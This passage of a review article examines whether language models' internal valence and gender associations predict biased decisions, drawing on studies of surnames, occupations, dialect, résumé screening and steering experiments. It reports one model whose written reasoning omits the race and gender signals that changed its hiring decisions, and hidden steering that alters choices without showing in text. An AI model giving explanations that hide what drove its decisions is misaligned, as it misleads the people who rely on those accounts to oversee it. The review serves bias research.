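A more recent comparison across models found large associations but almost no effect on decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on surnames from Chile, where some surnames are concentrated in Santiago's wealthy districts. The test used ten elite surnames, ten common ones, and ten rare ones as a control, because elite surnames also tend to be rare and a model might respond to rarity instead of status.

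Abdullah X measured the association by giving each model a surname and having it divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, and again among types of secondary school. The score was the average number of points assigned to high status. It therefore came from prompting rather than hidden states, and measured status rather than valence.

The decisions concerned 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the model scored each one under different surnames. Under a rule set in advance, Abdullah X treated a difference as practically zero if the data ruled out anything larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

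| Model | Association, elite − common (points) | Decision, elite − common (standard deviations) | Practically zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | unclear |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | unclear |
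| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | unclear |

Elite surnames drew significantly more high-status points than common surnames in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. They also drew more than rare surnames in all eight models, so rarity can't explain the association. Yet five models showed practically no difference in their decisions. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick had a small advantage for elite surnames that was close to the limit.

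Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201, with a p-value of 0.633. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. The calculation also used raw scores, although the models scored the profiles on very different scales. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is about −0.19. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of surname pair and model gave a correlation of 0.065.

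Results from individual models are better evidence. Gemini assigned elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, then gave nearly identical scores to applicants who differed only in surname. A model with a strong association can therefore still treat people equally, at least when it has a complete profile to judge.

Qwen scored profiles with a surname lower than profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would not have revealed this.

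When the models could decline to infer status, four always did. One of these, GPT-5.4 Mini, had shown a gap of 41 points when it had to choose, so refusing to state an association is not evidence that a model lacks it. Gemini, given the same option, inferred status from every elite surname and from no others.

The decisions were artificial and covered one language and one set of prompts. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs, try an English version and test DeepSeek through another provider, but dropped these checks because spending had reached $7.10, over a preset limit of $6.75.

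### Differences within one model

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, asked whether a model's internal representation of a name's gender is related to how well it recognises the occupation of a person with that name. They projected 470 first names onto a gender direction rather than a valence axis. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they built this direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", but they averaged each word's hidden states over 6,000 sentences. They then asked four small models to identify the occupation in biographies from 28 fields. Every name appeared in the same 270 biographies per field, giving more than 3.5 million prompts for each model.

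Changing the name in a biography could change the occupation Llama 3.1 8B gave. For one dietitian's biography, it answered "dietitian" when the person was called Bonnie or Laquinta and "personal trainer" when the person was called Hunter or Duc. For one pastor's biography, it answered "pastor" for Luis and "journalist" for Margarete.

For each occupation, An and colleagues calculated two coefficients:

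- The bias coefficient is the correlation between the percentage of women among people with a name and how often the model identifies the occupation correctly with that name. It was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors in Llama.
- The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between a name's projection onto the gender direction and the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation.

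Across the 28 occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. The internal coefficient missed some occupations with biased predictions, such as nurse and journalist, and wrongly flagged others, such as physician and accountant.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the "internal" coefficient also includes the model's output. To calculate it, a researcher has to run the task and record the probabilities of the answers. It is nearly the same calculation as the other coefficient, but it uses the projection instead of the real percentage of women and the answer's probability instead of its accuracy. The result shows that the gender direction captures something relevant to the predictions, but not that someone could use the vectors alone to tell which occupations will have biased predictions.

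BiasLens, a method from Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, does produce a score without running the task. It finds a direction for a concept, such as "food", by training classifiers to separate sentences about food from random ones. It then steers the model along that direction and records how its final hidden state changes. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features that are easier to interpret, converts the change into a concept vector c. The bias score compares a target concept t with two reference concepts, r₁ and r₂:

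score = | cos(c_t, c_r₁) − cos(c_t, c_r₂) |

Gao and colleagues compared the score with four output measures, using positive and negative sentiment as the reference concepts and six topics from restaurant and film reviews as the targets. Each measure tested whether a model classifies the sentiment of reviews differently when they mention a topic. Sentiment is close to valence, but the score compares concept vectors instead of projecting onto a valence axis, and the targets weren't groups of people.

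The agreement depended on the output measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was 1.00 with one measure and −0.94 with another. With only six topics, −0.94 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other except for one swap between neighbours. Only four of the twelve correlations across the three models reach 0.85, although the abstract describes the agreement as above that level.

The abstract also states that a patient's insurance status can lead a model to make biased diagnoses. The table offered in support contains only internal scores, such as 0.11 for surgery and type of insurance. A researcher would need to test whether such scores predict diagnoses.

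Sivakumar and colleagues found much stronger agreement within models, but both of their measures came from output. They gave four models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, then measured how much more often each model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she". One measure compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations, and the other used a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

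This shows that a model's occupational stereotypes keep the same pattern when the question's format changes, but it doesn't establish that hidden states would predict them. The size of the bias can change even when the pattern stays the same. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between "he" and "she" fell from 22% to 10% when the question was multiple-choice.

The pattern also persisted after instruction tuning, with correlations of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon between the original and tuned models. Tuning seems to have weakened the associations between gender and occupation only slightly, although the distillation study in the previous section was based on the assumption that it suppresses biased associations.

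### Before and after a change

Jeliński and colleagues provide the most detailed test of whether hidden states and output change together. They measured how far the hidden states for sentences about a group moved towards those for pleasant or unpleasant sentences after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). The group sentences were neutral, such as "[group] go to the park". The pleasant sentences included "She danced with pure joy in her heart", and the unpleasant ones "They lived under oppression for decades".

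Fine-tuning can stretch a model's vector space, so vectors from before and after are hard to compare directly. The method therefore describes each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. If e(x) is the average of the final hidden states in sentence x, and a₁ to aₘ are the anchors, the relative representation is:

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))]

Each number has the same meaning in both models, namely similarity to a particular anchor. The bias score B is the average distance from the group's sentences to the unpleasant sentences minus their average distance to the pleasant ones, using relative representations. A higher score means more pleasant. The shift is the fine-tuned model's score minus the original model's:

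ΔB = B(fine-tuned) − B(original)

Here is an invented example with two anchors and one sentence of each kind.

| | Group sentence | Pleasant sentence | Unpleasant sentence | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |

ΔB is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the group has moved towards the unpleasant sentence.

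To create models with different amounts of bias, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmless examples and another on a mixture that was half harmful, then blended the two copies' weights in five proportions, giving seven checkpoints in all. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They compared ΔB with changes on three benchmarks. WildGuardMix measures harmful responses, DecodingTrust measures agreement with stereotypes, and ToxiGen measures toxic text about particular groups. A negative correlation means bias rose as groups moved towards the unpleasant sentences.

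| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | full | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.37 |
| WildGuardMix | LoRA | −0.65 | −0.61 | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust | full | −0.84 | −0.82 | −0.34 |
| DecodingTrust | LoRA | −0.75 | −0.77 | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen | full | −0.62 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| ToxiGen | LoRA | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Fifteen of the 18 correlations are statistically significant. This count treats the groups within a checkpoint as independent, although they come from the same model. When the researchers resampled whole checkpoints instead, the confidence intervals excluded zero in 14 settings.

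Gemma's results are weak throughout. Jeliński and colleagues suspect this is because the model is smaller. Random variation in training may also contribute, since two Gemma checkpoints trained on the same data differed more in ΔB than two trained on different data.

Blending weights is an unusual way to make a model, so they also fine-tuned the original Llama model directly on seven mixtures containing 0% to 100% of the harmful dataset, three times each, which gave 21 more checkpoints. The correlation held, at −0.87 on DecodingTrust, −0.58 on WildGuardMix and −0.38 on ToxiGen. But nearly all the change came between 0% and 10%, where the average ΔB fell from 0.270 to −0.018 and the change in DecodingTrust bias rose from 0.040 to 0.496. ΔB therefore showed that a model had been trained on harmful data, but not how much.

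The sign of ΔB can be misleading. Jeliński and colleagues interpret a negative value as increased bias, but five of the blended Llama checkpoints had a positive average ΔB even though they agreed with stereotypes more than the original model did. In one, ΔB was 0.003 while the DecodingTrust score had risen by 0.716.

A change in scale might explain part of ΔB, as with raw projections, because the formula doesn't correct for how spread out the sentences are. Applying the method to sentences about chairs or the weather would show whether only sentences about groups of people shift.

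There is some evidence of a general shift. A measure of how far the representations moved, regardless of direction, correlated with WildGuardMix in Llama almost as strongly as ΔB did (0.67 against 0.68). On DecodingTrust, ΔB correlated more strongly (0.84 against 0.54), so direction matters there.

The method also doesn't identify which groups a model treats worse. The agreement comes from differences between checkpoints, and it disappears when the researchers subtract each checkpoint's average. On Llama, DecodingTrust couldn't have shown agreement about groups, because group explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in its scores. ToxiGen scores vary more by group, and the correlation within checkpoints had the expected sign in five of six cases.

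Refusals could also account for some of the link. A model that has learned from harmful examples may refuse fewer requests, which raises its harmfulness score even if its associations with groups stay the same. Jeliński and colleagues did not separate refusals from ΔB. They also created the bias through deliberately harmful training, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a subtler change, such as the side effects of training a model on medical records.

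Even so, ΔB takes about three minutes to compute, whereas DecodingTrust took 44 to 156 minutes per model. Developers with many checkpoints could use ΔB to choose which to test first.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, instead reduced an association before testing decisions. They retrained three small models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" until "women" and "men" became about equally likely answers. Their measure of the association also used output probabilities, not vectors. The gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

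They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk. Of 27 measures of inequality between men and women, 23 were better than in models that had not unlearned the association, but many only slightly. In Llama, the association gap had shrunk by about 90%, but the gap in how often the model predicted a high income for men and women fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. Llama probably learned most of the income gap from the task's training data, which unlearning didn't change. On credit risk, the gap in Llama's predictions more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118, although that dataset is small.

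The direction of these results supports a link between associations and decisions, but retraining changes more than the associations. Comparing the retrained models with models retrained for the same length of time on unrelated questions would show how much of the improvement came from weakening the association.

### Why the findings differ

Correlations tend to be highest when the two measures are most alike. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same calculation for both measures, and found correlations above 0.9. Abdullah X asked about schools and universities in one test and had models judge applicants in the other. None of these studies tested whether a current model's valence projections for a range of groups predict its decisions about those groups, which is what a user of a valence axis would most like to know.

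A correlation between association scores and biased output is also easier to find when the models vary widely in bias, as the checkpoints that Jeliński and colleagues trained did. Leaving out the checkpoints trained only on harmless data weakens the correlation with DecodingTrust from −0.87 to −0.22. In the surname study, most decision effects were close to zero, so the differences between models were largely noise, which no association score could have predicted.

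Small samples make both positive and negative findings unreliable. The table shows how large a correlation in either direction has to be to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

| Study | Units compared | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 review topics | 0.89 |
| Abdullah X | 8 models | 0.71 |
| Cao and colleagues, generated text | 12 models | 0.58 |
| An and colleagues | 28 occupations | 0.37 |
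| Sivakumar and colleagues | 40 occupations | 0.31 |

A comparison of eight or twelve models would usually fail to detect a real correlation of 0.5. Comparisons across models will often have this problem, because there are few models to compare and many are closely related. Comparisons within a model can include hundreds of names or groups.

Finally, an association has more influence when the task gives the model little other evidence. In half the sentences that Sivakumar and colleagues used, the pronoun could refer to either person, and in the other half only one reading was correct. With multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B's choices differed between "he" and "she" by an average of 49% on the ambiguous sentences and 7% on the clear ones, although the model and its associations were the same in both cases. This may also be why surnames had so little effect on decisions in Chile, where every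 profile gave the model relevant evidence.

A prompt can reverse the effect of an association. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with statements that contradicted stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation between Llama 3 8B's original bias and its answers fell from 0.98 to −0.62. In Falcon 40B, the same approach lowered it only from 0.97 to 0.87. An association score calculated without the prompt would be the same whether or not these statements were added, so it could not predict either result.

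## Causal tests, and associations that outputs conceal

A group can have a low projection and be treated worse even if the model doesn't use the valence axis. Suppose a model's hidden states encode valence and expected income, and the model scores loan applicants on expected income alone. A group with low values for both would have a low projection and receive low scores, but changing its valence would not change those scores.

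| Group | Valence | Expected income | Loan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Valence predicts the loan score perfectly, because the groups that writers describe less pleasantly are also the poorer ones. But if a researcher raises group C's valence from 0 to 2 and leaves the other number alone, its loan score stays at 1. Researchers can discover this by changing the hidden state and running the model again, but not from a correlation, however strong.

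Interventions can mislead too. If the estimated valence axis points slightly towards expected income, a push along it will change the loan score, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to valence. A push much larger than any natural difference between terms can also produce behaviour the model would never show otherwise. Good experiments therefore compare pushes in several directions and at several strengths.

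### Choosing between two meaningless zones

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* tested whether valence in a model's hidden states affects a later choice. Berg and Kaiser gave each model two arbitrary labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They told the model six times that it was in each zone, and each time asked for a few sentences about its experience there. In every turn about one of the two zones, they steered the model along the valence vector built from passages about states such as relief and dread. They then switched steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

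OLMo-2-32B, the main model tested, tended to favour a zone after pleasant steering and reject it after unpleasant steering. But steering also changed what the model wrote. In one session it called the unpleasant zone "downright terrifying", which gave it a reason in the text to avoid that zone. When the researchers ran the same text through the model again without steering, the text alone still shifted its choice.

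A second design kept the words the same:

1. The model writes all twelve descriptions without steering.
2. The researchers run this text through the model again, and steer it only during the turns about one zone. The model stores intermediate results for every token in its key-value cache, which later tokens draw on.
3. They switch steering off and ask the model to choose.
4. They compare its choice with the one it makes when they process the same text without any steering.

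The outcome is the choice margin, log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone). Since the text is identical in both conditions, any difference must come from the cache. In one session, pleasant steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which increased the odds of choosing that zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model named the same zone both times, so its answer alone would not have shown the effect.

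The effect was robust in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B, which showed the effect only when the question was which zone to avoid, and Gemma-3-27B, which tended to turn away from a zone after steering of any kind.

Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. As a harder control, Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These also moved choices less than valence did in the five models. Some moved choices the same way with either sign, which suggests a mild aversion to being steered. Changing the sign reversed the effect most clearly for valence. The valence effect also reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so a tendency to name the steered zone can't explain it.

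At full strength, the push was 15% to 70% of the typical length of a hidden state, depending on the model, and it covered whole passages. A single word is unlikely to change hidden states that much. But in the three models tested at lower strengths, the researchers could still detect the effect at one thirty-second of full strength, about 1% to 2% of the typical length. The effect also persisted when the conversation contained only the zone labels and empty replies.

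OLMo's developers have released versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could trace when the behaviour appeared. The effect was small in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. It grew after training on example answers, and grew most during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The valence vectors from all the stages had cosines above 0.995 with one another, so the base model already had practically the same axis as the finished one, although its choices barely depended on it.

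This result illustrates how an axis can exist without much influence on behaviour, although it comes from one model family. The base model's choices also barely depended on the visible descriptions, so it may simply have been bad at answering the question.

### From zones to groups of people

Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. But its predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, moved at least as much as its own preference did. The model seems to have treated the valence as a property of the zone that would affect anyone.

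If group terms work the same way, a term whose hidden state lies toward the unpleasant end of the valence axis could make a model less likely to pick a member of that group and more likely to predict that others would avoid them. A letting agent's chatbot might rank a refugee lower without writing anything unkind. It might also say that the neighbours would object, despite having no information about them.

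No experiment in the study involved a social group, and the effect may be weaker for social groups. The zones did not differ in any important way, so a small effect could decide the choice between them. Job applicants differ in qualifications, and that evidence may outweigh an association, as it seems to have done with the Chilean surnames. Developers also train models to treat groups of people equally, but they do not do this for arbitrary labels such as Zone K7. A first step would be to repeat the fixed-text design with two applicants who have arbitrary labels and identical records, then gradually improve one record and measure how much better it must be to outweigh the steering.

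### Removing an association

A researcher can also remove an association, instead of adding valence, and see whether behaviour changes. Early attempts on static embeddings removed less than they appeared to. Bolukbasi and colleagues set the gender projection of every supposedly neutral word to zero, and another group trained GloVe vectors to keep gender in one coordinate that users could drop. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original projections and used an algorithm to sort the altered vectors into two clusters without gender labels.

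| | Bolukbasi's method | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender, before | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clusters match original gender, after | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier identifies gender of new words, before | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Classifier identifies gender of new words, after | 88.9% | 96.5% |

The classifier learned from 1,000 words and then sorted 4,000 others, a task on which guessing would give 50%. After debiasing, "nurse" no longer lay closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The researchers write that the gender direction offers a way to measure a word's association but "does not determine it". They didn't test any decisions, so their result shows only that a system trained on these vectors could still learn to discriminate. A projection of zero after such debiasing is therefore poor evidence that the association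 has gone.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured decisions by asking models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the four open models had racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less in how often they recommended an interview. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture widened the gaps, to as much as 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

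The researchers then removed the difference inside the models. At each layer, they found a direction u of length 1 that separates texts about the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups' average projections. They moved every token's hidden state h to that midpoint:

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

For example, if u is (1, 0) and the groups average 3 and 1 on it, the midpoint b is 2. The hidden states (3, 5) and (1, 5) both become (2, 5), which removes the group difference and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. After this edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the projection to zero instead of the midpoint stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, another sign that zero is not a neutral point.

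The directions came from short artificial texts, but they also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni group of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan only roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

The result was better than with static embeddings, likely in part because the researchers changed every token at every layer, which gives a model less chance to rebuild the information from what remains. They also used a different success criterion, equal decisions, which a model can meet even if a classifier could still recover race from its hidden states.

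This experiment is strong evidence that the models used information about race and gender, but it provides little evidence about valence, because the researchers removed the entire difference between groups, including any difference in pleasantness. The bias also ran in the opposite direction from what association scores would suggest. The WEAT found White names closer to pleasant words in static embeddings, which would suggest an advantage for White candidates, but the models in this experiment disadvantaged them.

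### Fair answers to direct questions

The same hiring study shows that a model's explanations may reveal little about its decisions. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In a separate experiment by Berg and Kaiser, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool to clear any steering they had applied. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, compared with 4% to 5% under pleasant steering and about 7% under random steering. In one conversation, it called the tool and wrote in the same turn that it had no personal experiences.

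An early attempt to get past such answers looked at hidden states directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained a probe on harmless questions about which of two actions, emotions or numbers was "more positive". They then applied it to pairs that the models often declined to compare, such as Italy and Ethiopia. The probe calculates:

log [P(a preferred) / P(b preferred)] = θ · (h_a − h_b)

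Here h_a and h_b are the hidden states of the two words, and θ is the direction the probe learned. The right-hand side equals θ · h_a − θ · h_b, so the probe compares the two words' projections onto θ and outputs which is higher.

In Mistral 7B, European countries won 65.6% of comparisons with African ones. European countries won more often in 10 of the 13 models, and Western countries won more often than Eastern ones in 11. Win rates differed from an even 50% by an average of 8.6 points in a version of the Vicuna chatbot without safety training and 7.8 points in the ordinary version, so safety training seems to have changed these projections very little. After GPT-J, an older model, was trained further on a far-right message board, the share of comparisons won by left-wing ideologies fell from 71.3% to 44.7%, which suggests that the probe's results do depend on a model's training data.

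The probe's score may not measure prejudice. As with "refugee", a low score for Ethiopia could reflect famine and war. One of the three training sets also taught the probe to choose the larger of two numbers, which has no obvious connection to liking a country. The models had declined to answer, so there was no decision to compare with the score.

Later studies used indirect questions instead. Bai and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) adapted the IAT into a task that any chatbot can do. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes the task as follows. The model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to put a man's name or a woman's name next to each. The score is the share of career words given the man's name, plus the share of family words given the woman's name, minus 1. If a model gives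 "Ben" 6 of 7 career words and "Julia" 5 of 7 family words, it scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. Models that showed little bias on direct questions had significant stereotyped associations on 15 of the 21 topics that Bai and colleagues tested.

These output measures show that a model can answer two kinds of question differently, but not whether either answer matches its hidden states. The model may also recognise the task as a request for associations and give the pairing it predicts most people would make.

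### When "black" means a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside models for the source of this discrepancy. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its instruction-tuned version, which they call aligned. They used direct prompts to ask whether the model agreed that "black" was related to, say, a revolver, and indirect prompts to have it match "black" and "white" with such words.

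| | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the negative link to "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect: gives the negative words to "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment had made the direct answers much less biased but the indirect ones much more biased. To see how a model interpreted the two words, the researchers took the words' hidden states from the indirect prompts in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a question about whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. The score was the resulting increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase in the probability of "race". In the aligned model, it was 0.188 for the ambiguous prompts, almost the same as for prompts plainly about colours (0.189). For first names such as DeShawn and Jake, it was −0.345. The base model's scores were all close to zero.

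Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model fails to detect race, so its training against racial bias has no effect. Interventions on the 8B model support part of this conclusion. Inserting hidden states from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and training the early layers to represent the words as racial cut them to 42.3%. That training also reduced bias on direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the 8B model was openly biased before that training, unlike the 70B model in the table.

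The large model's answers may have had little to do with people. When racially distinctive names replaced "black" and "white", it assigned the negative words to the Black names only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. If the model treated "black" and "white" as colours, it would reproduce the unpleasant associations of black as a colour. The researchers count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for answers that people will read, but a pairing that meets it is weak evidence of concealed hostility towards Black people.

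The ambiguity of "black" could also distort measurements on a valence axis. If alignment makes a model treat "black" more as a colour word, the word's projection could fall without any change in how the model represents Black people. Comparisons of projections before and after alignment should therefore include unambiguous terms such as "Black people".

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race from hidden states, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding race. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the hiring task, the names already made race clear and the models acted on it, but in the matching task, the models first had to recognise that race might be involved. Making a model less sensitive to group membership could therefore reduce bias in hiring but worsen it in the matching task.

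### What reasoning changes

Apsel and Jones tested four families of models on the 15 topics from Bai and colleagues, with and without reasoning before the answer. A score of 0 means no stereotyped association, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

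Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in GPT and Claude but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is stronger evidence that reasoning caused the reduction, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT they had to compare GPT-4.1 with o3, which differ in more than reasoning.

A second experiment used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. People rate "cause" as neutral, but writers mostly use it with words such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" tends to appear with words such as "peace". Without reasoning, the models matched words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any model family. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is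 that it lets some models detect a stereotype and apply their fairness training. A projection taken from the group term in the prompt could miss that correction entirely, because in most current models the term's hidden state is fixed before the reasoning begins.

### Dialect without a group label

Projection requires a term for the group, but models can show prejudice even when no group is named. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English or Standardised American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. One set contained 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and a version with "I am".

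When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but for writers of African American English they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The dialect also changed verdicts in hypothetical trials where a single text was the only evidence. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for Standardised American English. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardised American English.

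Training on human feedback did not solve the problem. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives that the models openly linked with African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had such training. The average for adjectives linked with the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues also found evidence that the models had no general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar.

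The newest model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and no court would decide a case on one tweet, so the percentages don't predict what current systems would do. The result is still a serious problem for audits based on group terms, because a model could place "African American" at the pleasant end of its valence axis and still judge a speaker of the dialect harshly. A researcher could test for this by combining each tweet with a sentence such as "The person who wrote this is a person" and projecting the final word onto the axis, much as Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did with written descriptions. The researcher would need to match the tweets for meaning, since an unhappy tweet would lower the projection in any dialect.

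### Disposition or knowledge

A gap on the valence axis that doesn't appear in a model's answers may mean that the model is disposed to treat the group worse if the situation allows it. The dialect study makes this reading credible, because the models' decisions followed associations that their open statements contradicted. The zone experiments show that hidden valence can also change a choice without leaving a trace in the text.

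The gap may also reflect information that does not affect the model's decisions about people. A model needs to encode that many people dislike a group to process a news report about discrimination or write a believable bigot in a novel. Gemini's equal treatment of applicants with elite and common Chilean surnames fits this reading.

To distinguish the two, a researcher could close the valence gap between two group terms inside a model, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model both to make decisions about members of the groups and to describe how the public regards them.

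| Decisions about the groups | Answers about public attitudes | More likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| become more equal | stay the same | disposition |
| stay unequal or stay equal | become less accurate | knowledge |
| become more equal | become less accurate | both |
| stay the same | stay the same | the model doesn't use the gap, or the same information remains elsewhere |

The last row is ambiguous because, as Gonen and Goldberg found, removing one direction can leave most of an association in place. Repeating the test with a wider gap would help. If decisions become less equal as the gap grows, and pushes of the same size along unrelated directions have no such effect, the model is using valence. The added gap should stay within the range that occurs naturally between terms for people, since a push as large as the one used on the zones could create a disposition the model did not have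 before.
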